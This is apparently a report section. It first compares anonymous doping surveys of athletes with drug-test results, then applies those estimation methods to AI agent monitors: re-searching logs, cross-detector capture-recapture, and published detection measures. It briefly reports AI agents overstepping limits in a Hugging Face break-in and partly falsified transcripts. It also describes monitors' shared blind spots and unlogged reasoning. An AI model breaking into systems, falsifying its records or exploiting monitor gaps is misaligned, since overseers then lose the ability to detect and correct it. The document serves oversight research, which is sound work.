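### Anonymous surveys of athletes

Knowing how to beat a drug test gives an athlete no special advantage in a survey, where the only way to hide doping is to lie. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*.

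The survey gave athletes a reason to be honest. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday was between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to. About 32.9% of athletes should have had the harmless question, and half of those should have answered "yes", so

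**share who doped = (share who answered "yes" − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671**

The estimate was 43.6% at the World Championships, which corresponds to about 45.7% of athletes answering "yes". It was 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. Drug tests were positive for 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) at the World Championships and 24 of 670 (3.6%) at the Pan-Arab Games.

Some athletes answered so fast that they may not have read the questions. When Ulrich and colleagues excluded the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to about 30% and to between 45% and 49%, still far above the test results.

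A second survey at the same events gave much lower estimates. Athletes reported how many of five statements were true, four about birthdays and one about doping. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) estimated from the answers that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. They warn against assuming that the higher estimate must be closer to the truth, and they think the main weakness of such surveys is that respondents may not follow the instructions.

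In reply, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, point out that athletes had to keep the count in their heads and may have lost track. Applied to the same answers, a model that allows for undercounting puts doping at 36.7% and 39.9% or more. They also note that the method behind the lower figures put the use of vitamins and other supplements at 8.6%, while other studies of elite athletes find around 70%. This is a strong objection, since few athletes have a reason to hide taking vitamins. The higher estimates are therefore more plausible, but the disagreement shows how much the results of such a survey depend on its format.

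| | Positive tests | Lower survey estimate | Higher survey estimate | Positive tests as a share of estimated dopers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 0.5% | 21.2% | 43.6% | 1% to 2% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 3.6% | 10.6% | 57.1% | 6% to 34% |

At the World Championships, either survey implies that testing caught very few dopers. At the Pan-Arab Games, testing could have caught one in three dopers or one in sixteen. These shares aren't true detection rates, because the surveys covered doping over a whole year. An athlete who had stopped doping months earlier could test negative even if the laboratory made no mistake.

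*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* notes that surveys depend on athletes being honest about doping, so they probably underestimate it. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* points out that a single question about all banned substances and methods also can't reveal which ones athletes used. The gap between survey and test results therefore shows that many dopers go undetected, but not how many of them are skilled at evasion and how many just stopped doping early enough to test clean.

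### Searching old logs again

A tax office can't easily repeat an audit from ten years ago, but an AI developer that keeps its logs can search them again whenever it gets a better monitor. This makes look-back rates much easier to calculate, and the acts the new monitor finds can take the place of complaints and confessions. If a new monitor finds 50 confirmed acts of misbehavior in last year's logs and the old monitor had flagged 20 of them, the old monitor's look-back rate is 40%.

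Deep review also carries over well, because reviewers can return to the same run with new questions or restart the agent from a saved point to see whether it misbehaves again. Capture-recapture is easy to calculate from logs, but the independence it requires is harder to achieve. AI monitors often have similar training, and when Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, other judges became less accurate too. Detection-controlled estimation is mainly useful for human reviewers, who can each read only some of the runs. A developer can give every run to every AI monitor and see directly where they differ.

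The anonymous surveys used with people don't work for AI models, because a model has no privacy from its developer and a new session may not remember what an earlier one did. The closest substitute is evidence from outside the agent's own logs, such as customer complaints, payment records and the logs of websites it visited.

Searching a log again can't recover what it never contained. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, for example, were incomplete and partly falsified. Logs also lack any reasoning the model didn't write down. Activations are also rarely stored, but a developer that kept the model and the exact text can recompute them by running the text through the model again, then apply a probe that didn't exist at the time.

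A rerun also can't count toward a monitor's look-back rate if the monitor wasn't running during the original run. This excludes the test CyberScoop reports, in which OpenAI later tried its auto-review system on runs from the Hugging Face incident.

### Four measures that developers could publish

OpenAI's incident reports explain what happened in each case but don't show how much the monitors missed. Four other measures would help estimate this, although each can give too favorable a result.

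| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Look-back detection rate by severity | Of the cases proved without the monitor's help, the share it had flagged | The developer counts cases that came to light because of an alert |
| Share of incidents first found by outsiders | Incidents that someone outside the company noticed first, divided by all known incidents | Agents misbehave where outsiders can't see them |
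| Time to discovery | Days between the act and the moment someone recognized it as misbehavior | Slow discoveries from recent months are still to come |
| Overlap between detectors that read different things | Confirmed acts that each detector found alone, and acts that both found | The detectors share a blind spot |

Developers should publish the number of cases behind each look-back rate, and separate rates for minor and serious acts. A monitor that flagged 95 of 100 minor cases and 1 of 5 serious ones would have an overall rate of 91%. Developers should also say how many proved cases happened where no monitor was running, since a look-back rate covers only what the monitor reviewed.

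**Outsiders' share.** Outsiders find a lot of misconduct in other fields. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that detection of the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 depended less on auditors, investors and the securities regulator than on employees, the media and industry regulators. Developers should credit each discovery to whoever noticed the incident first, not whoever published it first. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in counts as an outside discovery, but the German wiki edits don't.

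**Time to discovery.** Developers could group incidents by the month in which they happened and update the figures as more come to light. They should also record when someone first saw a sign of trouble, which in the Hugging Face case was weeks before the break-in. Fast alerts don't guarantee early discovery, because the monitor must first detect the problem. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detection, according to CyberScoop.

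Raw counts of the acts each detector found alone and the acts both found would be more useful than a single estimate of the total, because readers could judge for themselves whether the detectors were independent. Developers could also report the results of a deep review of randomly chosen runs. Suppose a probe alone found 12 acts, a text monitor alone found 40 and both found 8. The estimated total would be 20 × 48 ÷ 8, or 120, which implies that the detectors missed 60. If reviewers then read a random 1% of the runs that neither detector had flagged and found three acts, that would imply about 300 missed acts. An estimate based on three acts would be very uncertain, but the developer would also have three examples of what both detectors miss.
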